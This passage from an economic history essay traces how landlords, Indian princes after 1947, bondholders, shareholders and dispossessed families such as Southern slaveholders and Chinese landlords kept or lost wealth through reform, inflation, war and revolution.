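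Landlords' choices about farming may also have affected the risk. *Land Reform and the Political Organization of Agriculture* (Conning and Robinson, 2001) presents a model in which how owners organise their farms can affect both the chance of a land reform and who benefits from it, so owners may choose with this in mind. The English landowners who replaced tenants with hired managers were partly responding to tax and tenancy laws. Japanese landlords who took fields back in 1945 were doing something similar, but most acted too late.

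The English families lost their land through hundreds of separate sales, so Clemenson's figures give a reasonable idea of the hazard in a country that escaped revolution and occupation, but almost no information about the chance of a sudden transfer. Japan's reform shows how much landlords can lose in such a transfer, but a single reform can't show how often they happen. If owners faced the English rate of loss plus a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of losing everything at once, about 30 per cent would keep some land for a century instead of 50 per cent. Neither case establishes whether 0.5 per cent is the right figure. A landlord in Japan would have found it hard to guess from his own experience, because tenants had farmed about 45 per cent of the country's land almost continuously since the 1910s.

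## Indian princes after British guarantees ended

British protection of India's princes ended on 15 August 1947. The Supreme Court of India, in *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao Etc. Etc. v. Union of India* (1993), counted about 554 princely states, with 48 per cent of the new country's land and 28 per cent of its people. Their rulers make an unusually clear cohort because they all lost British protection at once. But they were already survivors, because the British had annexed many other states before 1858.

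From 1798 Lord Wellesley, Governor-General for the East India Company, offered Indian rulers protection through "subsidiary alliances". A ruler who accepted could no longer make war or negotiate with other states on his own. Rulers of large states ceded territory to pay for troops under British officers, and rulers of small states paid tribute. In return, the Company protected them against invaders and their own subjects. In *The Story of the Integration of the Indian States*, a reproduction of a book he finished in 1955, Menon (2024) complains that this protection removed any reason to govern well and rewarded indolence. British officials called Residents often governed while the ruler bred racehorses or collected art. Many princes were therefore close to being idle owners of a state's revenue.

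### The doctrine of lapse

In 1833 Parliament ended the East India Company's trade and left it as a government that lived on taxes. Menon says the Company's policy changed from then on, partly because it wanted more revenue. Under the doctrine of lapse, which Lord Dalhousie applied between 1848 and 1856, the Company took over a dependent state if its ruler died without a natural heir. Hindu law let a childless man adopt a successor, but Dalhousie claimed the right to reject such heirs. The Company annexed Satara, Nagpur and Jhansi this way. GKToday's *Doctrine of Lapse and Initial Annexations* says critics objected that the policy broke the Company's own treaties of protection.

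Suppose each state changed rulers every 20 years, and one ruler in five died without a natural heir. If the British had applied the doctrine of lapse to every state from 1858 to 1947, only about 37 per cent would have lasted until independence (0.8 to the power 4.45, the average number of successions in 89 years).

The British also annexed states selectively. In *The Long-term Impact of Colonial Rule*, Iyer (2002) found that they concentrated on areas with high agricultural potential. Some princes may therefore have kept their states because the land was less worth taking, much as some Ottoman families kept estates too small to interest the sultan.

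After the revolt of 1857 the Crown replaced the Company. Queen Victoria's proclamation of 1858 promised to respect the princes' rights, and the British gave up the doctrine of lapse. Over the next 89 years they deposed individual rulers but annexed hardly any of the 554 states, which adds up to about 49,000 combined years of rule. The princes could learn very little from this record about their prospects once Britain left, because every one of those years depended on British power.

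### Accession and merger

The Indian States Committee (1929), an official British inquiry, had concluded that Britain should not hand the princes over to a government responsible to an Indian legislature without their agreement. Britain formally respected this by letting its powers over the princes lapse instead of transferring them, which left each ruler legally independent and without a protector.

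Most of the rulers were too weak to use that independence. By the committee's figures, which exclude some frontier states, 108 large states had 92 per cent of all princely revenue. The 327 estates and other small holdings had an average of about 2,450 people each.

Almost all the rulers signed Instruments of Accession in August 1947. These gave India control of defence, foreign affairs and communications, and left the rest to the princes. One instrument covered Kurundwad Junior, a small state ruled jointly by Raghunathrao Raja and a relative. According to Raghunathrao, the instrument did not commit them to accept any future Indian constitution. But the two rulers signed a merger agreement in February 1948 and handed over the administration on 8 March, less than seven months after independence.

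Menon, the senior official in the new Ministry of States, and his minister, Vallabhbhai Patel, arranged hundreds of such mergers. Scroll.in reports that Menon promised in December 1947 to leave 17 of the larger states as separate units, and that the government later broke this promise too. It merged 216 states into neighbouring provinces, combined 310 into six unions and put another 26 under central administration. Only Hyderabad and Mysore kept their borders.

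Patel later told the Constituent Assembly that nothing had compelled the rulers to merge, which is hard to accept as a general description. The Nizam of Hyderabad, the richest of them, held out until the Indian army invaded in September 1948. Everyone who signed after that knew that refusing could lead to invasion, and earlier signatories had no army that could have resisted India's. A few princes stayed on for some years as constitutional heads of the new unions, but by 1950 none of the 554 states still had a ruler who governed by hereditary right.

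### Ruling income and private property

A prince had seldom needed to separate his own money from the state's. The mergers forced him to, because India took the state's property and let him keep his own. The Supreme Court described the terms for Gwalior and its neighbours in *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India* (Shah, 1970). Each ruler had to list his private land, securities and cash by August 1948. If an item was disputed, a nominee of the Government of India made the final decision.

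Whether property counted as a prince's own or the state's depended partly on bargaining. The Nawab of Bhopal got the government to treat the income from his family's share in the state railway as personal. In Hyderabad, the Nizams had set aside crown lands, the Sarf-e-Khas, for their own use over some 200 years. A minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that these lands had brought in about 20 million rupees a year (*Oral Answers to Questions*, 1953). Members asked why the Nizam was receiving 10 million rupees and how income from such lands differed from a pension for a former ruler.

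That pension was the privy purse, a yearly tax-free payment in return for giving up power. Under the usual formula, a ruler received 15 per cent of the first 100,000 rupees of his state's average revenue, 10 per cent of the next 400,000 and 7.5 per cent of the rest, normally up to a million rupees. Asian Voice's *The Cost of Integration and Privy Purses* quotes Menon's comparison of this formula with two others, for a state with a revenue of 1.5 million rupees.

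| Formula | Purse in rupees a year |
|---|---|
| British Political Department | 300,000 |
| Deccan States | 162,500 |
| Usual formula (15,000 + 40,000 + 75,000) | 130,000 |

The rulers of the largest states received more than the limit allowed. Gwalior's ruler received 2.5 million rupees a year, while the ruler of Mathwar received 6,000. Time reported a total of 56 million rupees for 283 recipients, and the Supreme Court later put the total at about 58 million. There were about half as many recipients as states, probably because the holders of many tiny estates received a smaller allowance or none.

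Menon thought the cost of the purses was insignificant compared with what the rulers had lost. The states also handed over cash balances of 770 million rupees. At 5 per cent interest, that money alone would have earned 38.5 million rupees a year, enough to cover about two-thirds of the cost of the purses.

The government eroded the value of the purses without breaking any agreement, because the agreements fixed each purse in rupees and ruled out any increase. Indian consumer prices roughly doubled between 1950 and 1971, so by the end of that period an unchanged purse of 130,000 rupees bought about what 65,000 had bought at the start. Some purses also shrank when a ruler died. Bhopal's was to fall from 1.1 million rupees to 900,000, which by 1971 would have left the Nawab's successor with about 41 per cent of the original purchasing power.

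### The end of the purses

The rulers had strong guarantees on paper. Article 291 of the 1950 constitution charged the princes' privy purses to the central government's main fund, which put them beyond parliament's annual vote on spending. Article 362 required legislatures and governments to have due regard for the rulers' privileges. Patel told the Constituent Assembly that the rulers had done their part by giving up power, and that failing to pay them would be "a breach of faith".

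He had seen that the bargain was weak because the princes gave up their states at once, while India's obligations were to last for generations. By the time a later government wanted to stop paying, the princes had nothing left to withhold. Private members were already asking the Rajya Sabha (1968) to delete one or both articles.

In September 1970 Indira Gandhi's government tried to abolish the purses by amending the constitution. The bill passed the lower house but fell one vote short of the required two-thirds in the Rajya Sabha, where the vote was 149 to 75. Within hours the president signed an order that withdrew recognition from every ruler, which also stopped the payments.

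Several princes sued. The government's lawyers argued that India had inherited the British Crown's supremacy over them and that the purse was only a political pension. In December 1970 nine of the Supreme Court's eleven judges ruled against the government. Shah, writing for seven of them, held that the princes had become citizens when their states joined India. The government therefore needed legal authority to act against them, and it had none for an order that abolished rulership altogether. Mitter, one of the two dissenters, also thought the order was unjustified but believed the constitution barred the courts from hearing the case.

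The victory lasted a little over a year. Gandhi won a large majority in the 1971 election, in which some former princes ran to oppose abolition. Vijaya Raje Scindia of Gwalior and her son won seats, while the former Nawab of Pataudi got barely 5 per cent of the vote in his constituency. The Twenty-sixth Amendment, which took effect in December 1971, repealed both articles and extinguished all rights to the purses. At least one former ruler, Sethu Lakshmi Bayi of Travancore, later recovered her allowance in court and received it until she died in 1985.

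Raghunathrao challenged the amendment in 1972. Soon afterwards, India's Supreme Court developed the doctrine that parliament may not amend the constitution in a way that destroys its "basic structure". His lawyers argued that the guarantees belonged to that structure because the princes had joined India in reliance on them. The court unanimously rejected this argument in 1993. The judges said that the constitution had kept its identity without the purses, and that a court could not turn a moral obligation into a legal one.

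The guarantee protected the princes while their opponents lacked the votes to amend the constitution, as it did against the president and cabinet in 1970. But it could protect them from a two-thirds majority only if judges were willing to rule that no majority could abolish their pensions. A few hundred princes with no remaining power had little chance of persuading judges to do so, especially when they were claiming a privilege that no other citizen had.

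### What the families kept

The amendment did not affect the private property that the princes had listed in 1948. ThePrint says that the merger agreements let all the rulers keep their palaces and certain other property. The purses were easier to abolish than this property because nobody but the princes depended on them. The princes held their property under much the same law as other Indian owners, so a government that simply seized it would have alarmed many people who were not princes.

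Governments could still take a great deal of property through ordinary law. In the 1950s and 1960s Indian states abolished many landlords' rights to collect rent and limited how much farmland a family could own. National guidelines of 1972 lowered the limits to 18 acres or less of the best irrigated land, and 54 acres of dry land. Families often avoided the limits by dividing land among relatives on paper, so states took less land than the limits suggest.

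The Urban Land Ceiling Act of 1976 threatened the grounds of city palaces. In the largest cities it limited vacant land to 500 square metres per owner, and it capped compensation at 200,000 rupees however much land the owner lost. Bhim Singh, the former ruler of Kota, challenged the Act, and the Supreme Court upheld nearly all of it in 1981. But state governments granted many exemptions and took possession of only a small part of the surplus land.

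Taxes did most harm to families whose wealth brought in little cash. India introduced estate duty in 1953 and a yearly wealth tax in 1957. In an invented example, a family paying 2 per cent on a second palace worth 5 million rupees would owe 100,000 rupees a year, even if the building stood empty. A tax-free privy purse of 130,000 rupees could have covered that. In the early 1970s the top rate of income tax was above 90 per cent, so a prince already in the top band would have needed at least 1.3 million rupees of extra income to replace such a purse.

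Some families responded by going into business. The Jaipur family had turned the Rambagh Palace into a hotel in the 1950s, well before the privy purses ended. Like the English owners who opened their houses to visitors, these families kept their property partly because they began to work.

Inheritance divided other fortunes. The Supreme Court of India (2019) ruled that a Nawab's private property belonged to all his heirs under Muslim law, not only to the son who had succeeded him as Nawab. His merger agreement had given him a purse of 700,000 rupees. The family still had a valuable estate 70 years after the merger, but it would now have many owners.

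Nobody seems to have followed the 283 purse-holders as Clemenson followed 500 English estates. The lists of private property would be a good place to start. The Ministry of States' *Printing of inventories of private properties of Rulers of the former Indian* (1953), a file in the National Archives of India, suggests that some of the lists may still exist. Until someone does this work, the well-known palace hotels are a sample of survivors.

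The later history partly supports Assadi, who cites some of these royal houses. Many of the families kept palaces and private land after 1948, and so held property through a change of regime as well as a conquest. But they lost their governments, nearly all of their states' revenue and eventually their pensions. A prince who had lived on his pension and owned little else could lose almost his whole income in 1971, even if the state took none of his buildings.

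## Holders of bonds and shares through war, inflation and revolution

Yale University owns a bond that still pays interest more than 370 years after its issue. *A living artifact from the Dutch Golden Age* describes how a water board that maintained a dike near Utrecht issued it in 1648 to borrow 1,000 guilders from a churchman, Niclaes de Meijer, and promised him or any later holder 5 per cent a year for ever. Like the Indian princes' pensions, the bond pays a fixed sum, but that sum has had far longer to lose its value.

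The board cut the rate to 3.5 per cent and then to 2.5 per cent before the end of the seventeenth century, which halved the yearly payment from 50 guilders to 25. Inflation has since removed most of the payment's value. At the wages given in *Money in the 17th century Netherlands*, 50 guilders was nearly eight weeks' pay for an outdoor labourer. A Yale curator who collected the interest in 2015 received 136.20 euros for twelve years. That is 11.35 euros a year, less than an hour's pay at today's Dutch minimum wage.

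Yale bought the bond at auction in 2003 for its historical interest. It paid 24,000 euros, according to Business Insider's *Yale is about to collect interest on a bond from 1648*, and would need more than 2,000 years of interest to earn that back. The New York Stock Exchange has an older bond from the same board. The banker Albert Andriesse bought it as a curiosity and gave it to the exchange in 1938, two years before he fled the Netherlands to escape the Nazis. These bonds have lasted for centuries, but they are no evidence that any family kept one for long.

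They are also a tiny part of what the board sold. The E-Sylum's *Perpetual Dutch Bond's 400th Birthday* (2024), a reprint of a Financial Times article, says that the board issued more than 50 bonds after a flood in 1624 and that only one of them survives. That survival rate doesn't show how many lenders lost their money, because the board may have repaid many of the loans in full and holders may have mislaid other bonds. The head of the present water board told DutchNews that seven of its old bonds are still live and that the board knows where five of them are. To find out how the original lenders fared, a researcher would have to look for the board's accounts.

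Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst credit the bond's survival to the board's power to raise its own taxes in *Infinity has a price*. The board kept paying in full in 1810, when the Dutch state defaulted on its debts after France annexed the country. In 1648 the bond had paid about the same rate of interest as Dutch government debt, so investors seem to have thought the two equally safe. They had no obvious way of knowing which would still be paying after 1810.

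### French savers and the Russian loans

Before the First World War, French families bought huge quantities of bonds from tsarist Russia. Their government encouraged them because Russia was an ally. Early in 1918 the Bolsheviks repudiated the tsarist debt, including all foreign loans. Russians of modest means could exchange up to 10,000 roubles of domestic bonds for a new loan, but the French holders, perhaps a million and a half people, got nothing.

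Kim Oosterlinck's history of the affair, *Hope Springs Eternal* (2016), describes how the bonds kept trading in Paris long afterwards. Buyers hoped that the Bolsheviks would fall or that another government would pay in Russia's place. France sent troops to fight the Bolsheviks but withdrew them without recovering the money. The bondholders had the support of a powerful state, but it could do little about a decision made in Moscow.

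Russia finally agreed to pay in 1996, when it was starting to sell bonds abroad again and the old default had become an embarrassment. Under the settlement, completed the following year, it paid France 400 million dollars and both governments dropped their claims. About 316,000 holders of old Russian securities registered for a share, an average of less than 1,300 dollars each. Bondholders' associations complained that this was around 1 per cent of what the securities were worth.

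A study that recorded only whether debts were eventually settled would count this debt as a success. The register is also a poor guide to how many people lost money in 1918, because it includes only those whose families had kept the certificates for eighty years.

### The German inflation

German lenders lost almost everything even though no one repudiated the debts. A dollar cost 4.2 marks before the First World War and 4.2 trillion in November 1923. Someone who had lent 10,000 marks before the war could get the whole sum back in notes worth a hundred-millionth of one pre-war mark. The government gained the most, as its internal war debt of about 154 billion marks had shrunk to the equivalent of 15 pre-war pfennigs.

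In November 1923 Germany's supreme court ruled that borrowers could not pay off mortgages in worthless paper money, because this broke their duty to act in good faith. Creditors also organised politically, and many of them were middle-class voters whom the conservative parties needed. In July 1925 parliament restored part of the value of the old debts.

| Claim to 10,000 marks lent before the inflation | Amount restored, in new marks |
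|---|---|
| Mortgage | 2,500 |
| Company bond | 1,500 |
| Government bond held since before July 1920 | 1,250 |
| Government bond bought later | 250 |

The new mark had the same official gold value as the pre-war one, but prices were about 40 per cent higher, so the mortgage lender recovered less than a fifth of his purchasing power. Over thirty years, the government drew lots to choose which of its long-standing creditors to repay. People who had bought its bonds later, many of them speculators, received no interest.

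The state made private debtors repay a larger share of their debts than it repaid of its own. Still, German creditors did far better than the French holders of Russian bonds, probably because they could sue and vote in the country that had ruined them. But West Germany's currency reform of 1948 converted most private debts at ten old marks to one new one, which would have cut the mortgage lender's remaining 2,500 marks to 250.

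People who had borrowed to buy houses or factories before the inflation kept the property and owed almost nothing in real terms, although later taxes took back some of the gain. Two families with equal fortunes in 1913 could therefore have ended up with very different wealth if one had lent and the other had borrowed.

### Capped interest rates in Britain and America

Britain and the United States came out of the Second World War with enormous debts. Neither repudiated its debt or had a hyperinflation, but bondholders still lost money. Reinhart and Sbrancia (2014), in *The Liquidation of Government Debt*, attribute much of this to financial repression, in which a government holds interest rates below the free-market level and stops savers from moving their money elsewhere.

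During the Second World War, America's central bank, the Federal Reserve, promised to buy government bonds at prices that kept the rate on the longest ones at 2.5 per cent. It continued until an agreement with the Treasury in 1951. Savers who wanted a higher return had few alternatives. Banks could pay no interest on current accounts and only limited interest on savings. Americans could not legally own gold bullion until the end of 1974, and from January 1946 they had to pay for shares entirely in cash, although the authorities later relaxed that rule. In Britain, exchange controls made it hard to move money abroad.

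Some holders also gave up the right to sell. In 1951 the Treasury offered a bond at 2.75 per cent that nobody could resell, in exchange for marketable bonds at 2.5 per cent. William McChesney Martin, a Treasury official, said that some people would think it "a trick issue", and agreed with them.

With rates held down, moderate inflation was enough to shrink the debt. Suppose a government owes a sum equal to the country's yearly output and pays 2.5 per cent interest while prices rise by 5.5 per cent. The real value of the debt falls by about 3 per cent of output that year, even though lenders receive every payment on time. Reinhart and Sbrancia call this liquidation, and calculated the real interest rate on the public debt of 12 countries between 1945 and 1980. The table gives the rates for six of these countries.

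| Country | Average real interest rate | Worst year |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium (to 1974) | 0.5% | −7.4% (1974) |
| United States | −0.3% | −13.6% (1946) |
| Britain | −1.7% | −11.2% (1975) |
| Japan | −2.7% | −65.6% (1946) |
| Italy | −4.6% | −56.8% (1945) |
| France | −6.6% | −34.5% (1948) |

(Some years are missing for Belgium and France.)

At the average British rate, someone who reinvested all his interest for 36 years would have ended with about 54 per cent of his original wealth in real terms. At the American rate, he would have kept about 90 per cent. To reinvest all his interest, though, he would have needed another income to live on. American prices rose about 4.6-fold over the period, so a rentier who lived on his interest and got his money back in 1980 could buy only 22 per cent of what it would have bought in 1945.

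Some British lenders did much worse than the average. In 1946 and 1947 the chancellor, Hugh Dalton, sold bonds paying 2.5 per cent interest that the government never had to repay. By the end of 1974, £100 of these bonds sold for about £15, and retail prices had more than tripled. A lender who sold then got back less than a twentieth of the original purchasing power.

Reinhart and Sbrancia estimate that Britain and America liquidated debt worth 2 to 3½ per cent of GDP a year on average. Their earlier version (2011) put it at 3 to 4 per cent. The later figure covers only the years when real interest rates were negative. According to their table, these were half of all years in America and two-thirds in Britain, though their text gives slightly lower shares. Multiplying the later figure by all 36 years would therefore greatly exaggerate the total.

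They also tried to estimate the government's total saving, including in years when real rates were positive but artificially low. They had to guess the free-market rate, which nobody can observe because nearly every country had similar controls at the time. If that rate would have been between 1 and 3 per cent in real terms, the American government saved between 1 and 2.1 per cent of GDP a year.

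Reinhart and Sbrancia roughly estimate that the controls mattered more than surprise inflation over the period as a whole, although surprises became more important in the 1970s. Many savers may therefore have seen the losses coming but been unable to avoid them. Reinhart and Sbrancia also point out that most voters don't notice this kind of tax, which makes it attractive to governments that would lose votes by raising an ordinary one. The state protects a government bondholder's title, but as the borrower it also gains when the bonds lose value.

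### Foreign bonds since 1815

A list of only Russia, Germany and the post-war controls exaggerates the danger, because these cases are well known because of their losses. *Sovereign Bonds Since Waterloo* (Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2022), the most thorough study of lending to foreign governments, reaches a much more favorable result. For the years 1815 to 2016, the three economists gathered 266,000 monthly prices from the London and New York markets for bonds that governments had issued in foreign currencies. The bonds came from up to 91 countries, and the prices cover defaults, both world wars and every global financial crisis of the period.

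After inflation, these bonds returned more than 6 per cent a year on average, which was 3 to 4 percentage points more than British or American government bonds and roughly as much as shares. Defaults were common, but Meyer and colleagues found that complete repudiation was rare across more than 300 debt restructurings, and that the median loss was less than half of what creditors were owed. In *Sovereign Haircuts* (2023), Clemens Graf von Luckner and the same three economists put the average loss at about 45 per cent and find that it hardly changed over two centuries.

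Lenders came out ahead because they charged high interest. In a hypothetical example, an investor holds bonds from many countries that pay 8 per cent after inflation. Each year 3 per cent of the countries default, and each default costs their lenders 45 per cent. Defaults then cost the investor 1.35 per cent a year, which leaves a return of 6.65 per cent. Someone who lent to only one of these countries would have a 60 per cent chance of going through at least one default in 30 years.

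An investor who holds the bonds of many countries still loses capital if he spends the whole 8 per cent interest as income. His capital shrinks by 1.35 per cent a year, so after 30 years he has only about two-thirds of it left. Part of the interest compensates him for the risk of default, and he needs to save that part to keep his capital intact.

The history of bondholders and shareholders is some of the best evidence that owners can prosper for generations without working or commanding an army. One explanation is that most governments wanted to borrow again, so they had a reason to repay. Veitch described a similar self-enforcing agreement between medieval kings and their lenders. The Bolsheviks, who did not expect to need French savers, repudiated Russia's debts, and Russia settled only once it wanted foreign lenders again. Creditors sometimes had armed help too, as in 1902, when British,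 German and Italian warships blockaded Venezuela partly over unpaid debts.

Meyer and colleagues find the returns hard to explain because they were higher than the record of defaults and losses seems to justify. Investors may have been overcautious, or bonds may have been hard to sell in a crisis. Lenders may also have been charging for the risk of a catastrophe that did not occur. If so, the high returns partly reflect luck, and returns over the next two centuries could be worse even if nobody misjudged the risk.

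The study also leaves out losses from inflation, the main way the German, British and American holders lost money. A government cannot print another country's currency, so it cannot inflate away a foreign-currency bond. The study's good results for these bonds are therefore compatible with heavy losses on domestic debt over the same years.

London and New York are also unusual. Neither had a revolution or a foreign occupation after 1815, and both stayed open to foreign capital for most of the period. A resident of St Petersburg could have bought very similar bonds in 1910, but to keep them he would have had to get them out of Russia before the Bolsheviks found them. The study was designed to measure the risk that borrowers would not pay, not the risk that a lender's own government would take his bonds.

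### The stock markets of 1900

Shareholders have no fixed claim for inflation to erode, and their long-run record looks excellent. According to the *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026), one dollar invested in American shares at the start of 1900 grew to 3,296 dollars by the end of 2025, after inflation and with dividends reinvested. That is 6.6 per cent a year, against 1.6 per cent for long-term government bonds. Shares also returned more than bonds in all 21 countries with continuous records since 1900.

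Few owners can have earned anything like that 3,296-fold gain, because it is calculated before tax and costs, with nothing spent for 126 years. An owner who spent 4 per cent of the fund each year would have ended with about 18 times the original sum, and one who spent 6 per cent with about 1.3 times.

The requirement that records be continuous also leaves out the worst losses. UBS, which publishes the yearbook, counts 23 markets with histories starting in 1900. The requirement excludes two of them, Russia and China, where communist revolutions wiped out the shareholders after 1917 and 1949. Stock exchanges reopened in both countries around 1990, but the old shareholders had no claim on the new companies.

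Of these 23 markets, 21 (91 per cent) never had a total loss. The share for all markets was probably lower, because the list includes only those with usable records. Bucharest and Cairo also had exchanges before the First World War, and governments later took over most of the companies that traded there. China's losses, however, were not quite total. After taking control of private firms in 1956, its government paid many former owners 5 per cent a year on the official value of their shares for about ten years.

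Even markets that avoided a total loss could ruin most of their investors. Earlier editions of the yearbook estimate that shareholders in Germany and Japan lost around nine-tenths of their wealth, after inflation, during the Second World War and its aftermath.

In *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (1999), Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann tried to correct the usual reliance on American data by assembling share prices for 39 markets, including several that war or nationalisation had interrupted. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3 per cent a year after inflation, faster than in any other country. The median for the others was 0.8 per cent.

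These figures leave out dividends, so they understate what investors earned. But they do show what happened to the capital of a rentier who spent the dividends. Over 75 years, the American rate of 4.3 per cent a year multiplies capital about 24 times, while the typical country's 0.8 per cent multiplies it 1.8 times. An heir living on dividends in the typical country would have kept the fortune's value and added a little to it, a respectable result but far below the American one.

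The median also gives small and large markets equal weight. Large markets tended to do better, and Jorion and Goetzmann found that a world index weighted by the size of each economy did only slightly worse than the American market alone. The poor returns of the typical country would have had little effect on an investor who spread money in those proportions.

In *Stocks for the Long Run?* (2022), Aizhan Anarkulova, Scott Cederburg and Michael O'Doherty estimated how often long-term investors lose money, using returns from 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019. They classified countries by how developed they were at the time, so countries that later declined were still included. They then simulated many 30-year histories by joining randomly chosen stretches of real ones. In 12 per cent of these, an investor who held a broad range of one country's shares and reinvested all dividends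 ended up with less than he started with, after inflation. The same method applied to American data alone gave about 1 per cent.

Shareholders can lose money over decades even without war or confiscation, as happened in Japan. After thirty years, an investor who bought the Japanese market at the end of 1989 and reinvested every dividend had lost about a fifth of his money, adjusted for inflation, although his title to the shares was secure throughout.

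American railways are a more encouraging case, and they bear on Millidge's argument that growth dilutes the original owners. Dimson and colleagues report that railways fell from 63 per cent of the American stock market in 1900 to less than 1 per cent today. Yet railway shares outperformed the market, so their owners could grow richer while their industry became almost irrelevant. But an owner who wanted influence over the economy would have had to buy into new industries.

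### Spreading property across countries

Many of these losses struck one country at a time, which suggests that owners could protect themselves by spreading their property across several. If each of 20 countries independently has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of seizing all private property, a person with everything in one country has a 22 per cent chance of losing it all within 50 years. If she instead divides her property equally among the 20 and leaves it there, she can still expect to lose about 22 per cent of it, ignoring any growth, but the chance that she loses more than half is well under 1 per cent.

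Spreading property across countries makes the loss predictable without reducing its average size, and good investment returns can easily make up for it. Russia had roughly 6 per cent of the world's stock-market value in 1900. Losing 6 per cent of a portfolio once in a century reduces returns by about 0.06 percentage points a year. That hardly matters to a diversified investor, but Russian shareholders with nothing abroad were ruined.

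The benefits of holding shares from around the world have continued in more peaceful times. Dimson and colleagues find that between 1974 and 2025, doing so gave investors in the vast majority of 32 markets a better return for their risk, provided they hedged against currency movements.

Owning property abroad protects against seizure at home only if the owner's government can't reach it. During the Second World War, Britain required residents to hand over many of their American securities, which it needed to pay for imports, and compensated them in sterling. The post-war exchange controls that Reinhart and Sbrancia describe had a similar effect, since they kept people's savings in the country where the government was borrowing. Governments tend to impose such controls when investors most want to move their money abroad.

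Owning property abroad also adds the risk that the owner's country will go to war with the country where the property is held. During the First World War, the Allies seized German-owned businesses and securities, including investments that prudent Germans had made in New York and London before 1914. The Treaty of Versailles let the Allies keep the proceeds. Germany was supposed to compensate the owners, but much of what it paid was in marks that were quickly becoming worthless.

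Diversification helps much less when the same event affects every country. If the example of the 20 countries also includes a 0.1 per cent chance per year of an event that takes all private property in all of them, the chance of losing everything within 50 years is about 5 per cent. Dividing the property among 200 countries would not reduce it.

Some shocks have been wide enough to hurt investors almost everywhere. Both world wars and the oil crisis of 1973–74 were among the six worst episodes for the large stock markets since 1900, according to Dimson and colleagues. After 1945, a cautious lender who divided his money among the governments of Britain, America, France, Italy and Japan would have lost in real terms in all five. Of the 12 countries that Reinhart and Sbrancia studied, only Belgium paid a positive real rate on average. Reinhart and Sbrancia think savers accepted low returns partly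 because they could find little better elsewhere.

Holding different kinds of property gives some protection in a crisis. Since 1900, shares or bonds have several times lost more than 70 per cent after inflation, but a fund with 60 per cent in shares and 40 per cent in bonds has never fallen by more than half. Such a fund depends on markets and courts that still recognise both claims. A government that abolished private property, as Russia's did, would take both.

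An investor who spreads her money across the world's markets in proportion to their size also gets less variety than she would have in 1900, when no single country dominated. By the start of 2026 the United States accounted for around 62 per cent of the value of the world's shares, so she would have well over half her money in companies that one government could tax, regulate or seize.

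## Families that grew rich again after losing their property

One of Millidge's readers claimed that the heirs of Europe's nobles are still rich. If so, some of their families may have lost their land and earned new fortunes. Two large studies of families that lost property through war or revolution both found that later generations regained much of their position.

### Slaveholders' sons after the American Civil War

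In 1860 about half of the wealth of the American South consisted of legal claims to enslaved people. Emancipation cancelled those claims, and owners outside Washington, D.C., received no compensation. Nobody should have held such property, but losing it affected the owners' finances as a total seizure would have.

In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) followed the families through the census. They linked about 200,000 white Southern household heads from 1860 to 1870, 350,000 sons to 1900 and 130,000 grandsons to 1940. They focused on families in the richer half of the country.

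The war impoverished almost everyone in the region. The median white household lost 38 per cent of its wealth in ten years. The paper reports a fall of 75 per cent at the 90th percentile, but the ratios it gives of 90th-percentile to median wealth (14 to 1 before the war and 10 to 1 after) imply a fall of about 56 per cent. To isolate the effect of emancipation, Ager and colleagues compared households that had been equally wealthy in 1860, with and without surnames common among local slaveholders.

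| Generation | What the census shows | Families with slaveholding surnames, compared with equally wealthy Southerners |
|---|---|---|
| Fathers, 1870 | Reported wealth | Up to 15% less |
| Sons, 1900 | Typical wealth for their occupation and county | No less, and 5–15% more at the very top |
| Grandsons, 1940 | High-school attendance | 3–5 percentage points more likely |

A surname is only a rough guide to who owned slaves. After allowing for this, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson estimate that actual slaveholders ended up with 38 per cent less wealth than neighbours who had been equally rich but owned no slaves. About half of all wealth in 1900 was inherited, so the sons should have been at least 5 to 8 per cent behind, but they weren't. In the published version (2021), the researchers conclude a little more cautiously that the sons "almost entirely recovered" and the grandsons drew level.

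The 1900 census did not record wealth, so the study had to assign each son the typical wealth of men with his occupation in his area. It therefore shows that slaveholders' sons returned to good occupations in prosperous places, but not that they owned as much as their neighbours. The neighbours had also become much poorer. In 1870, the richest families with slaveholding surnames had about 73 per cent less than Northerners who had been equally rich, and between a quarter and a third of the general Southern loss remained in the sons' generation.

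Most planters also kept their land. Proposals to break up the large estates had failed by 1866. Land prices in the Deep South fell by 60 per cent, but the sons still inherited something to rebuild with. Planters lobbied for laws that restricted the movement of freed workers and gave landowners first claim on what their tenants owed. So these families lost one kind of property but kept another, along with much of their political power.

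Ager and colleagues tested several explanations for the recovery.

- Inherited ability is unlikely, because the results hardly changed when they allowed for differences between surnames.
- Business skill doesn't fit well either. In towns, where the comparison families often owned shops or factories, slaveholders' wealth fell up to 35 per cent behind, yet their sons caught up.
- Experience of running plantations can't be the main reason, since the sons of small slaveholders recovered too, as did those in counties that grew little cotton.

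The remaining explanation was connections. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry women whose families had been 5 to 10 per cent richer before the war than those of comparable brides. Historians have found similar ties in business. In North Carolina, more than 60 per cent of the owners of new textile mills came from prominent planter or farming families. Edward Copelan, from a Georgia plantation family that had lost much of its wealth, took a job as a clerk and later became a successful merchant.

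The evidence on marriage is indirect because it relies on guessing each wife's family from her first name, age and state of birth. The published version says only that marriage and other elite connections "may have aided" the recovery. Other slaveholders' families fared worse. Igor Martins, Jeanne Cilliers and Johan Fourie found that in the Cape Colony, where Britain paid owners partial compensation, the sons of those who received less lived shorter lives.

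### The grandchildren of Chinese landlords

Chinese landlords lost far more. In the land reform of the late 1940s and early 1950s, the Communists redistributed over 40 per cent of the country's farmland and killed a great many landlords. Officials gave every rural family a class label, which children inherited. Until the late 1970s, a landlord label could keep someone out of university or a good job.

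Alberto Alesina and four co-authors studied what happened next in *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020). They combined local archives with census data and a modern household survey that recorded families' old class labels. The revolution had worked as intended for one generation, since the landlords' children had little or no economic advantage over other people. But the grandchildren of the old elite earned 16 per cent more than those of other families and, according to a later version of the paper, had about 11 per cent more years of schooling.

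Since the families had lost their land and their children had often lost access to education, the economists looked for something parents could still pass on at home. The elite's grandchildren were more likely to think that hard work brings success, more favourable to markets and education, and less troubled by inequality. This fits with families passing on values, but people who have done well may also come to believe in hard work because it worked for them. The later version puts more weight on skills and on family ties, which survived the revolution.

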